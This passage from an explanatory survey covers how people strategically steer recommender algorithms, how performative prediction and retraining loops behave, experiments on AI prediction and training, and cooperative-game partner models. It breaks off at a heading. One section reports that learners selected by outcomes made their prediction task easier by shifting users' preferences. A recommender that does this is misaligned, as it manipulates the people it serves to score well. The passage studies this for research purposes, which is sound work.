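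A more puzzling null result is that the descriptions had no detectably larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on those who did not. In the formula, beliefs about the algorithm matter only to someone who expects it to choose something for them later, so the effect should have been larger for the first group. Cen and colleagues suggest that people brought habits from real music services. Those who expected no recommendations may also have wanted to help the researchers learn what people like, and so gave feedback in the form they had read would count.

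### Could participants have been pleasing the researchers?

Telling participants that an algorithm tracks their likes is an obvious hint to use the like button. They may then use it because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Cen and colleagues give several reasons why this effect can't explain all their results.

Their best evidence is that people who expected recommendations made more clicks in total on the buttons for pausing, going back or jumping ahead, which the instructions never mentioned. Each participant also saw only one of the two accounts of the study's purpose, so they couldn't compare them and guess what the researchers were testing. But the account that promised recommendations also described an algorithm that would try to learn the participant's preferences, which may have encouraged people to be more active.

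People who read that the algorithm would weight listening time more heavily gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instructions implied that other signals would matter less.

The last argument is that younger people responded more strongly. The prospect of recommendations raised the number of fast skips by 5.6 among people under 35 and by only 1.3 among older people. A demand effect would presumably affect both groups similarly, though younger and older people could also differ in how they try to please a researcher. The researchers had planned to compare people under 25 with everyone else, but raised the cutoff to 35 because only 72 participants were under 25.

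A difference between frequent and infrequent users of music services gives the strategic explanation some further support. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, and the prospect of getting them raised the number of likes and dislikes they gave by 4.7, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users (p = 0.03).

### What people report doing on real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. On average across ten separate sessions, ChatGPT classified 47% of the answers as clearly describing strategization, 28% as not describing it and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is a rough estimate, as its standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategization, which may have prompted people to say yes.

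The answers are more informative about what a recommender would get wrong. One participant liked a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. An algorithm that treated the like as a sign of enjoyment would be wrong about the song but right about the genre. Others withhold likes to avoid hearing too much of one artist, or keep a separate YouTube account for links from friends. One YouTube user clicks like on videos they dislike and dislike on videos they enjoy to be "purposefully unpredictable", so an algorithm that treated their likes as signs of enjoyment would learn almost nothing.

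*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey about TikTok in which nearly 60% of respondents said they deliberately curate their feeds. One person watches videos from the "correct" category to the end even when a video doesn't interest them. Another is seriously interested in religion but hides this from TikTok, which they find too frivolous a place for it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

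These surveys show that many people believe they are steering an algorithm, but not how much of a platform's data this behaviour affects, because someone who remembers one calculated like counts the same as someone who plans every click. A platform could find out by giving randomly chosen users different accurate facts about its algorithm and comparing what they do next. Cen and colleagues call for field experiments on real platforms, where people have to figure out the algorithm for themselves.

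### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

People also change their behaviour to influence how an AI will treat others. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. Participants accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and if a participant rejected one, both sides got nothing. Rejecting an offer always costs money, but people often reject low offers because they find them unfair.

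In the first experiment, about half of the 213 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ on higher offers. They may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with 335 participants, therefore included a group training an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group (p < 0.001).

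Participants chose differently when they believed an algorithm was learning from their choices, but whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference. The researchers hadn't told participants how the AI would learn, so they were guessing, as were the job candidates who presented themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor.

Rejecting a $3 offer cost a participant at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average, because the bonus was only 5% of earnings from one randomly chosen round. Larger stakes might well reduce the effect, since people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved.

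Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments and found that people kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, participants came back two or three days later and played as before, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. During training, a webcam icon reminded people that an AI would learn from their choices. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the icon, so feeling watched is unlikely to fully explain it.

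Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. A session of about five minutes is a short time to form one, and participants may instead have repeated what they did last time to be consistent. Whatever the reason, a developer can't recover people's ordinary behaviour just by telling them the training is over.

It is also unclear whether participants were deliberately teaching. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, researcher Wouter Kool cautions that they may not have been thinking about future consequences. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports him with three new experiments, in which participants trained an AI that would later respond to either their own proposals or other people's. Those who would later make proposals to the AI could earn the most by accepting low offers, because they would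 get money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. So people change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning, but they don't necessarily work out what to teach it to earn the most.

Suppose people are offered $3 out of $10. They ordinarily accept 80% of the time, but only 65% of the time when they know they are training an AI, and they always accept $5. An AI that proposes splits and wants to keep as much as possible would ordinarily do best by offering $3, which leaves it 0.8 × $7 = $5.60 on average, compared with $5 from an even split. From the training data, however, it would estimate that offering $3 leaves it only 0.65 × $7 = $4.55, so it would offer an even split. It would underestimate how often people ordinarily accept $3, but people would get the fairer AI they seem to want.

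The same kind of error could be dangerous in other settings. In the St. Louis Post-Dispatch article that GovTech republished, Lauren Treiman says that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. Drivers in St. Louis often drive through short yellow lights, so a car that had learned only from their careful driving might stop at one when the driver behind expected it to keep going.

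### When strategization helps the platform

In Cen and colleagues' 2023 model, the platform first commits to an algorithm. The user, who knows how it works, then decides how to respond. In one of their examples, a film service assumes that each viewer likes only horror, only comedy, or everything.

Suppose a viewer likes 80% of the horror films on offer and 40% of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service classifies her as liking everything and shows her equal amounts of both, and she clicks on 60 of every 100 recommendations. If she never clicks on a comedy, the service classifies her as liking only horror and shows her almost nothing else, and she clicks on about 80 of every 100. This classification is wrong about comedies, but the error makes up for the service's crude set of viewer types, so she sees more films she likes and the service gets more clicks.

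Cen and colleagues prove that if the algorithm is fixed and the user and platform have the same payoffs, a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a naive one. With a fixed algorithm, this also holds if the platform gains from every click, while the user gains from clicking on items they like and loses from clicking on the rest.

This behaviour can mislead the platform when it wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the film service considers showing everyone half horror and half comedy, whatever they click on. Its records show that the viewer clicks on 80% of horror films and no comedies, so it expects 40 clicks per 100 films. But once her clicks no longer affect what she sees, she has no reason to avoid comedies, and she clicks on 60. Lucas raised the same difficulty about economic policy, with firms in place of viewers. Cen and colleagues prove that, under some technical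 conditions, the platform's error can be nearly as large as possible, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform's user models can describe nearly any behaviour. They prove that such cases exist, but not how often a real platform would meet one.

More detailed user models can also hurt the service. The viewer's trick works because "likes only horror" is the user type that matches her clicks most closely, and it gives her a feed she enjoys. If the service adds a type that matches her clicks better but gives her a feed she likes less, she may change how she clicks again, and the service may end up with fewer clicks than before.

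Ordinary product tests can mislead for the same reason. Cen and colleagues point out that when a new algorithm gets more likes, people may be less happy with its choices and pressing the like button more often to correct them. A company that sees the increase will probably conclude that people prefer the new algorithm.

A platform might respond by ignoring likes and measuring how long people pause on each post. Once users find out, they can change how they scroll too. Waiting before using new data probably wouldn't help much, because people tend to think about how a platform will use their behaviour, not when. Cen and colleagues propose offering users a choice of algorithms and ways to give direct feedback, so that they don't have to use clicks to signal what they want.

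### Why people with minority tastes may hide what they like

Haupt and colleagues modelled a service that first shows new users a random mix of videos and then recommends one kind of content based on what they watched. Everyone tends to like the mainstream videos, while other videos appeal only to the majority or only to a minority. The service assumes that people watch what they like. It classes someone as a minority user if they watched any minority video, or if they watched neither mainstream nor majority videos. Everyone else gets majority videos.

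Suppose a minority user in this model likes 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of minority videos and no majority videos, and cares twice as much about the later recommendations as about the first phase. People watch very little in the first phase, so if she watches whatever she likes, there is a 19% chance that she will watch something mainstream but nothing from the minority category. The service would then recommend only videos she dislikes. On the model's scale, that risk makes her worse off by 0.35, while skipping every mainstream video makes her worse off by 0.30. She therefore skips them, and the service wrongly concludes that minority users dislike mainstream videos.

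Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch minority videos they don't like. Some of their survey respondents described doing something similar, but the worked example doesn't establish it. Under the example's stated rule, someone who has skipped all mainstream and majority videos is certain to get minority content, so she gains nothing by also watching videos she dislikes. A more general theorem in the paper does show that some users will distort what they watch if they care enough about future recommendations.

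In this model, the harm arises even though the service's interests match its users', because the service interprets each person's behaviour in the light of what similar people did. When minority users exaggerate, the service gets an exaggerated picture of the whole group. The finding that strategization can't hurt a platform whose interests match the user's concerns the film service, which deals with only one viewer. With two groups of users, each member of the group that exaggerates would be at least as well off if the others in it watched what they liked.

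The paper suggests that the service could assume the minority is larger than it appears in the data, or choose early videos that people are likely to enjoy but that still reveal their tastes. It could also promise that watching mainstream videos won't affect recommendations. Minority users who believed the promise would lose nothing by watching those videos.

### Rating things for other people's benefit

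Many recommenders use one person's behaviour to predict what another will like, so people can also try to change a stranger's feed. Fedorova and colleagues were inspired by campaigns in which users deliberately engaged with work by marginalised authors because they thought TikTok's algorithm was suppressing it.

Their model recommender fills in a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. It has too little data to fill every cell directly, so it looks for a few patterns of taste that account for most of the table. Suppose 90 readers all like the same 10 popular books and another 10 readers all like the same 10 niche books. The weight of each pattern, called its singular value, is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the popular books and √(10 × 10) = 10 for the niche ones. If the recommender can recover only patterns with a weight above 15, it misses the niche pattern and recommends popular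 books to everyone.

Readers of popular books can prevent this by also rating a niche book highly, which gives the niche pattern enough weight for the recommender to keep it. If they do this too much, the recommender will treat them as niche readers and recommend books they don't want. Within those limits, some niche readers get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The added ratings make the recommender less accurate about what the helpers like but more accurate about the people they want to help.

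The platform can gain as well, even though the helpers may see their campaign as a protest. It benefits if it values accurate recommendations, because niche readers get books they prefer, or if it values engagement, because the helpers rate more books than they otherwise would.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015 based on readers' past reading. They then altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. They added one of ten niche books to each record, plus one, three or seven earlier books by the niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers could improve significantly, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

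A real campaign would have to persuade those readers to take part, and few would be likely to recruit 80% of them. The method can also serve less generous purposes. Bots and organised negative reviewers also exploit the fact that one person's recommendations depend on other people's ratings.

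## What happens when a system retrains on behaviour it has shaped

As with the delivery robot, retraining a model on people's new behaviour can change that behaviour again. Depending on how strongly people respond, a model that is repeatedly retrained can stop changing, keep shifting back and forth, or end up worse than other models the company could have used.

### Performative risk, stable points and optimal points

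Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the basic mathematics. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, a score for the size of the errors, on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people generate once a company deploys θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on one data point Z, the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

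PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_S = argmin_θ E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

To find the optimal model, we score each candidate on the data that people would generate if the company deployed that candidate. To check whether a model is stable, we score every candidate on the data that people generate under the model already in use. Retraining makes the second comparison again and again, each time on data from the latest model:

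θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, so people respond to the current model, not its predecessors. This is a strong assumption. The regulars on the delivery robot's street needed weeks to learn that it always stopped, and the people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept rejecting low offers after the training ended.

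### A worked example

Suppose a video service predicts that viewers will watch a channel for x minutes a day, and displays the channel more prominently when the prediction is higher. Viewers then watch for 5 + 0.4x minutes on average. If the service retrains to minimise squared error, its new prediction is the average viewing time in the latest data.

If the service starts by predicting 10 minutes, people watch for an average of 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 minutes. It retrains and predicts 9, and people watch for 8.6. The next average is 8.44, and the predictions settle at 5/(1 − 0.4) = 8.33. Each round shrinks the gap to that value to 0.4 of its previous size. The final prediction is correct on average, but people watch for 3.33 of those minutes only because of the prediction.

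A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a delay of x minutes on a road, and so many drivers avoid the road that the actual delay is 22 − 1.2x. A forecast of 10 minutes would come true. But if the app starts with a forecast of 11, the delay is 8.8 minutes, and retraining then gives forecasts of 8.8, 11.4, 8.3 and 12.1. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the one before. The forecasts never settle, though the swings can't grow forever because a delay can't be negative.

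Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable point. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 if it predicts less. A road would behave like this if drivers avoided it whenever the forecast chance of a jam was 50% or more, and caused a jam whenever it was lower. Retraining would alternate for ever between predicting a certain jam and predicting none. A constant forecast of 50% has the lowest performative risk, although the road would then always be clear.

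### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities satisfy a condition. One is the sensitivity, ε, which limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions of data they produce differ by at most εd. They measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the video example, raising the prediction by a minute moves viewing times by 0.4 minutes, so ε is 0.4. In the road example, ε is 1.2.

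Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If β is small, a small change in the data can't pull training strongly in a new direction. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards. A sharply curved loss has one clear lowest point, which moves only a little when the data shift, whereas a small shift can move the lowest point of a nearly flat loss a long way.

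Retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. With squared error and a single number to predict, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which the video service meets but the traffic app does not.

If any one of these assumptions doesn't hold, retraining can fail. If the loss is a straight line, for example, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining can jump between the two ends no matter how weakly people respond.

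The condition for convergence is cautious, however, because it covers the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, using a formula to determine how applicants would adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. A variant that takes one small training step per round also converged when applicants could change little, although none of the settings tested met its theoretical condition for convergence.

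### Why a stable prediction need not be the best

In the video example so far, the stable prediction is also the optimal one. That changes if the prediction affects how much viewers differ from each other. Suppose prominence attracts both devoted viewers and people who leave at once, so that the standard deviation of viewing time is 0.6x. The average squared error is the square of the average miss plus the square of the standard deviation:

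PR(x) = (5 + 0.4x − x)² + (0.6x)²

| Prediction | Average viewing time | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 (stable) | 8.33 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 4.17 (optimal) | 6.67 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Retraining can't find the better prediction because it treats the spread in the latest data as fixed. If the service predicted 4.17 minutes, people would watch for 6.67, and retraining would eventually raise the prediction back to 8.33.

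The optimal prediction is too low by 2.5 minutes on average, but it has the smaller error because it makes viewers easier to predict. An optimal prediction can also be too high. In a coin-flip example based on the one by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin comes up heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model correctly predicts 75%. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, because the higher prediction moves the coin further from even odds and makes its flips less uncertain. "Optimal" in this theory therefore means having the least error, which can conflict with calibration and needn't be good for the people whose behaviour the model predicts.

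Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together if people respond weakly and the loss changes slowly with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where these conditions don't hold. The stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, and the gap between its risk and the best model's can be arbitrarily large. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is certain to converge in that range, so a company could retrain until its model settles and end up with the worst one available.

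Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data never give a reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. If people respond strongly enough to predictions, there can be several stable points. Suppose cars keep their speed when they predict that pedestrians will wait at a crosswalk, and slow down when they predict that pedestrians will cross. If 90% of pedestrians wait for cars that keep their speed but only 20% wait for cars that slow down, then predicting that 90% will wait and predicting that 20% will wait are both stable. The company's data would confirm whichever prediction it started with. The cautious pedestrians whom Waymos drove past may have been in a loop of this kind.

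### Which signals survive retraining

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) argues that retraining often reduces a model's early mistakes rather than amplifying them, even when the model has a large influence on people. As in the video example, the paper treats the average outcome as a stable part plus a multiple of the prediction. The stable part, which might be the quality of a video, doesn't depend on the predictor.

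Suppose people would watch one channel for 5 minutes and another for 2 minutes without any promotion, and the slope is 0.4 for both. The service's predictions settle at 8.33 and 3.33 minutes, whatever it predicted at the start. Both are inflated, but the first is still 2.5 times the second.

With a slope of 1.5, the predictions for the first channel would grow from 10 to 20, 35 and 57.5. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, here a penalty on large predictions, which divides every update by 1 + δ. Retraining converges if the slope, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ. With δ = 2, the predictions settle at 3.33 and 1.33, again in the ratio of 2.5 to 1. But people would then watch the channels for 10 and 4 minutes, three times as long as predicted. A recommender that only has to rank the channels would still work, but an automated car needs predictions accurate enough to distinguish 30% of pedestrians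 stepping aside from 80%.

Hardt also considers rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This recovers the right order however strong the positive feedback is, but it can be slow. If the model's display ranking has nine times the influence of quality, the guaranteed improvement is 10% a round, so reducing the error in direction to a tenth of its original size can take about 22 rounds.

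The reassuring result about order depends on the model influencing every item equally. Suppose one channel has a baseline of 5 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and another has a baseline of 4 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Their predictions settle at 8.33 and 10 minutes, so the channel that people like less gets the higher prediction because its audience is easier to sway. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and with them the stable point is no longer a simple multiple of quality.

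A company can sometimes calculate where retraining will end without waiting for it. The first three predictions in the video example were 10, 9 and 8.6. The second change was 0.4 times the first, so the slope is 0.4, the baseline is 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 and the stable point is 8.33. This works only if nothing else changes. If a holiday raises the baseline to 5.3 before the second round, the third prediction is 8.9, and the same calculation gives a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.4, so the company would greatly underestimate its own influence.

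Real responses are seldom linear. Hardt shows that a curved response can still lead to the same simple recursion if the loss has a matching shape. For example, if the log-odds of a click rise linearly with the model's score, then retraining with the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes behaves like the video example on the log-odds scale. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is realistic for people, who respond to what a system does and never see its parameters.

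*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) measures sensitivity by how much the prediction errors change from one deployed model's data to another's, which a company can calculate from samples. The paper's classifier converges if this sensitivity multiplied by C, the weight that training gives to mistakes, is below 1. The company chooses C, so it can try to meet the condition by lowering C, but a low value can make the classifier fit the data less well.

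Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Here the stable signal is human-written text. If it makes up 10% of each new training set, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth every round. A company that models pedestrians has no such signal, because footage of streets without robots doesn't show how people behave around robots.

### Simulated recommenders and uniform behaviour

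Long before this theory, researchers had simulated recommenders that learn from their own effects. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) created communities of 100 artificial users with fixed tastes. At every step, each user picked one item and ten new items appeared. Users knew nearly all of what an item was worth to them, but they favoured items near the top of the list. An item in second place counted for 57% of its apparent worth, so a user would choose an item worth 0.5 in first place over one worth 0.8 in second.

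Chaney and colleagues compared several common recommenders with an ideal one that knew every user's tastes, using two versions of a simulation. In one, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps. In the other, it retrained at every step after the tenth, on all the data so far. Users' tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour could change. They report that the feedback loop made users' choices more alike without making users better off, and that more rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were also those whose behaviour had become most uniform.

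The finding about uniformity depends on the measure. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, then calculated how many items both had chosen as a share of all the items either had chosen. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that the study picked the pairs using the recommender's own estimates of taste, which change whenever it retrains. On that measure, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. Pairing users by their true tastes is just as reasonable, and it gave different results in almost the same simulation. The original results were also averages over only ten runs. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for such simulations, repeated the set-up with 400 runs per recommender to average out the noise.

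Chaney and colleagues also describe a bias in how companies often test new recommenders, and this point doesn't depend on the measure. The companies use logs of what people chose in the past. People chose from what the old recommender showed them, so the test favours new recommenders that resemble the old one.

### The incentive to change what people want

Users' tastes can also change, and a recommender can then do better by changing them. Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of whether a learning algorithm will improve its results in this way. The algorithm has to predict two random numbers that are zero on average, so predicting zero for both minimises its expected error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error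 at the current step, but removes the other number's entire variance from the error at the next step.

Ordinary training passed the test, because it adjusts each prediction to the current error and ignores later effects. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst 20%. Many of these learners failed the test. The selection step compares learners after their predictions have had time to take effect, so it favours those that have made their own task easier. In the video example, ordinary retraining moves towards 8.33, while selection by results can reach 4.17. A company that tries out several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most accurate predictions is doing a similar selection by hand.

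In a news recommender simulated by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. It also caused larger changes in who used the service, for the same level of performance. They had built the simulation so that interests would drift in any case, so the result shows only that the training method can speed up the drift. They also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the minimal tests but not in the news simulation.

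*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests a different remedy, penalizing the recommender for shifting users' preferences. It scores each recommender by how much simulated users value its choices, and the score depends on whether it uses their original preferences or their changed ones. The table shows one of its comparisons.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
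|---|---|---|
| Those that users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those that users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty does best when judged by the preferences it has produced, but worse than nothing when judged by the other two sets of preferences. A company that measures satisfaction only at the end would choose this recommender. The penalty requires a model of how people's preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Researchers can check that model in a simulation, but on a real platform they would have to estimate it.

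### Users who consume less to resist drift

Users can also protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. After each click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the recommended item. If the user doesn't click, the item is left out of the average.

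In the main example, the weights are 0.25 for the original opinion, 0.2 for the current one and 0.55 for the item. A user who starts at −1 and always clicks on items at +1 moves to 0.10 after one click and 0.32 after two, and levels off at 0.375. If the user then stops clicking, the opinion falls to −0.39 at the next step, then to −0.73, and continues towards −1.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare three habits a user might have: always clicking, clicking less and less until they stop, and clicking less only while their opinion has drifted past a limit they chose. If the user enjoys every item equally and cares as much about keeping their original opinion as about enjoying content, always clicking is worth −0.19 in the long run on the paper's scale, and stopping altogether is worth 0. The third habit can be worth more than either, up to 0.5.

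These results follow largely from the assumptions. The user returns to the original opinion because the equation pulls everyone back once they stop clicking, and one article moves a committed opponent to slight support because the item's weight is so large. The proofs also assume that the platform recommends the same item forever, so it never learns from the user's refusals. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a later version, adds friends and random clicking to the model. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's own, the probability of clicking falls towards zero. The platform can still influence the user indirectly, through friends who keep clicking.

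If people do behave like this, a recommender that retrains on clicks will get less and less data from users who resist and more from those it has already influenced. Fybish and Susnjak describe this general pattern as a sampling feedback loop, in which a group shrinks in the training data with each round and can disappear from it.

### Evidence from real platforms

None of these recommender studies used real users. Field evidence is stronger for the separate steps of the loop than for the whole loop. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite online shopping research finding that people tend to follow recommendations, even random ones. They also cite a field experiment on social media, news consumption and polarisation. Hardt cites work from 2024 to support the view that a model's influence in real settings is too large to treat as a small error. The music-player experiment showed that people also adjust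 their clicks to steer a recommender.

To show the whole loop, researchers would have to follow a platform through several rounds of retraining, with a comparison group whose behaviour never entered the training data. Even then, people in that group might pick up new tastes from friends who use the platform.

### Experiments with an AI that claims to predict people

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured how real people respond to being predicted. Its four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, use a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always earns $1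 more than taking only B. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect to find $3 in box B if they take it alone and nothing in it if they take both. In reality the researchers chose the predictions, and the AI made none.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% took only box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. The chat made no detectable difference, and 42% of them took only B. Over both experiments, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). At the observed rates, people would lose 10.7% of their possible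 earnings if box B were always full and 42.9% if it were always empty.

The reason people did this is less clear. Participants in the second experiment thought on average that the AI would be right 62% or 63% of the time, though they had no information about its accuracy. With these payoffs, someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted would take only B if they thought the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. The average belief was below that, and people who took only B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that people must also expect to follow through on the choice they anticipate making. They couldn't measure this expectation for individuals, so they estimated it for each group from the same choices they wanted to explain.

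Some participants may have misunderstood the game. One expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and so did the opposite, which would mean choosing an empty box. The 15% to 26% who gave up the dollar when a random device had filled the box also had no good reason to.

The third experiment put 303 people in three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will attend interviews elsewhere, and they must choose whether to accept another interview. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did. Predictions by human experts therefore also had the effect, and it was larger than with AI in these situations, where no money was at stake.

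In the fourth experiment, 201 people made the original choice five times and learned the prediction and their winnings after each round. For 100 of them the AI always predicted that they would take only B, and for the other 101 it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds (p = 0.002) because people changed their choices while the predictions stayed the same. The rise came mainly from the group predicted to take both boxes. By the last round only 30.6% of that group took only B, so the AI was right about 69% of the time. In the other group it was right about half the time throughout.

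Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though ordinary learning from rewards could also produce it. When the AI always predicted both boxes, box B was always empty, so anyone who took only B earned nothing and had a reason to switch to taking both. When it always predicted only B, people who took only B earned $3 every time and could easily overlook the $4 they would have got by taking both. Participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, so growing trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain why their choices changed.

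The 30.6% is still higher than the 15.3% who took only B with a random generator, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. But the random-generator group came from the second experiment and chose only once. In the AI group, people who took both boxes saw the AI get it right, so not everyone had watched it fail.

A company that retrained on the last round from this group would find that most people take both boxes, and it would keep the prediction. The prediction is therefore stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, even though the researchers picked it without knowing anything about the participants. The company's records would show the AI's accuracy rising from about half to more than two thirds.

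## How partner models fail in cooperative games with people

Researchers who build partners for cooperative games want an agent that plays well with a stranger from the start, before it can be retrained on people's reactions. They therefore have to decide in advance what kind of partner to train it with. Each choice assumes something about people, for example that they are skilled or that they care only about points. Many of these researchers use the same cooking game, which makes it possible to see what changed as they dropped one assumption after another.

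### The cooking game Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players each control a chef in a small grid kitchen. At each time step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for it to cook. They then pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns both players 20 points.

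The kitchens make it hard to do well without anticipating the other player. In Coordination Ring, the floor is a loop, and the chefs block each other unless they walk the same way around. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs, and one has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots.

Assuming that the other player will play perfectly is also riskier when the two share a score. In a competitive game such as Go, this assumption is safe because the opponent's mistakes only help the program. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program that assumes perfect play expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program chooses a path worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 when the partner plays imperfectly.

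### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. At first both copies move more or less at random. Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn points more likely, and each copy adapts to the other's behavior. If both happen to walk clockwise slightly more often in Coordination Ring, walking clockwise leads to fewer collisions, and eventually both always do it. They have settled on a convention, an arbitrary solution that works because both follow it. Each copy's policy is now close to a best response to the other's, but neither has learned how to respond to a partner who walks counterclockwise.

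A self-play agent in effect uses itself as its model of a human. To test this model, Carroll and colleagues calculated how much probability the agent would have given to each action that real players took. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the action the person chose. Lower scores are better; a p of 0.5 scores 0.7, and a p of 0.001 scores 6.9. Self-play agents scored much worse than models trained on human games. The researchers also had to set a minimum of 0.001 for p to keep the calculation from overflowing. This improved the self-play agents' scores the most, because they were most often confident in a wrong prediction.

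### Training against a cloned human

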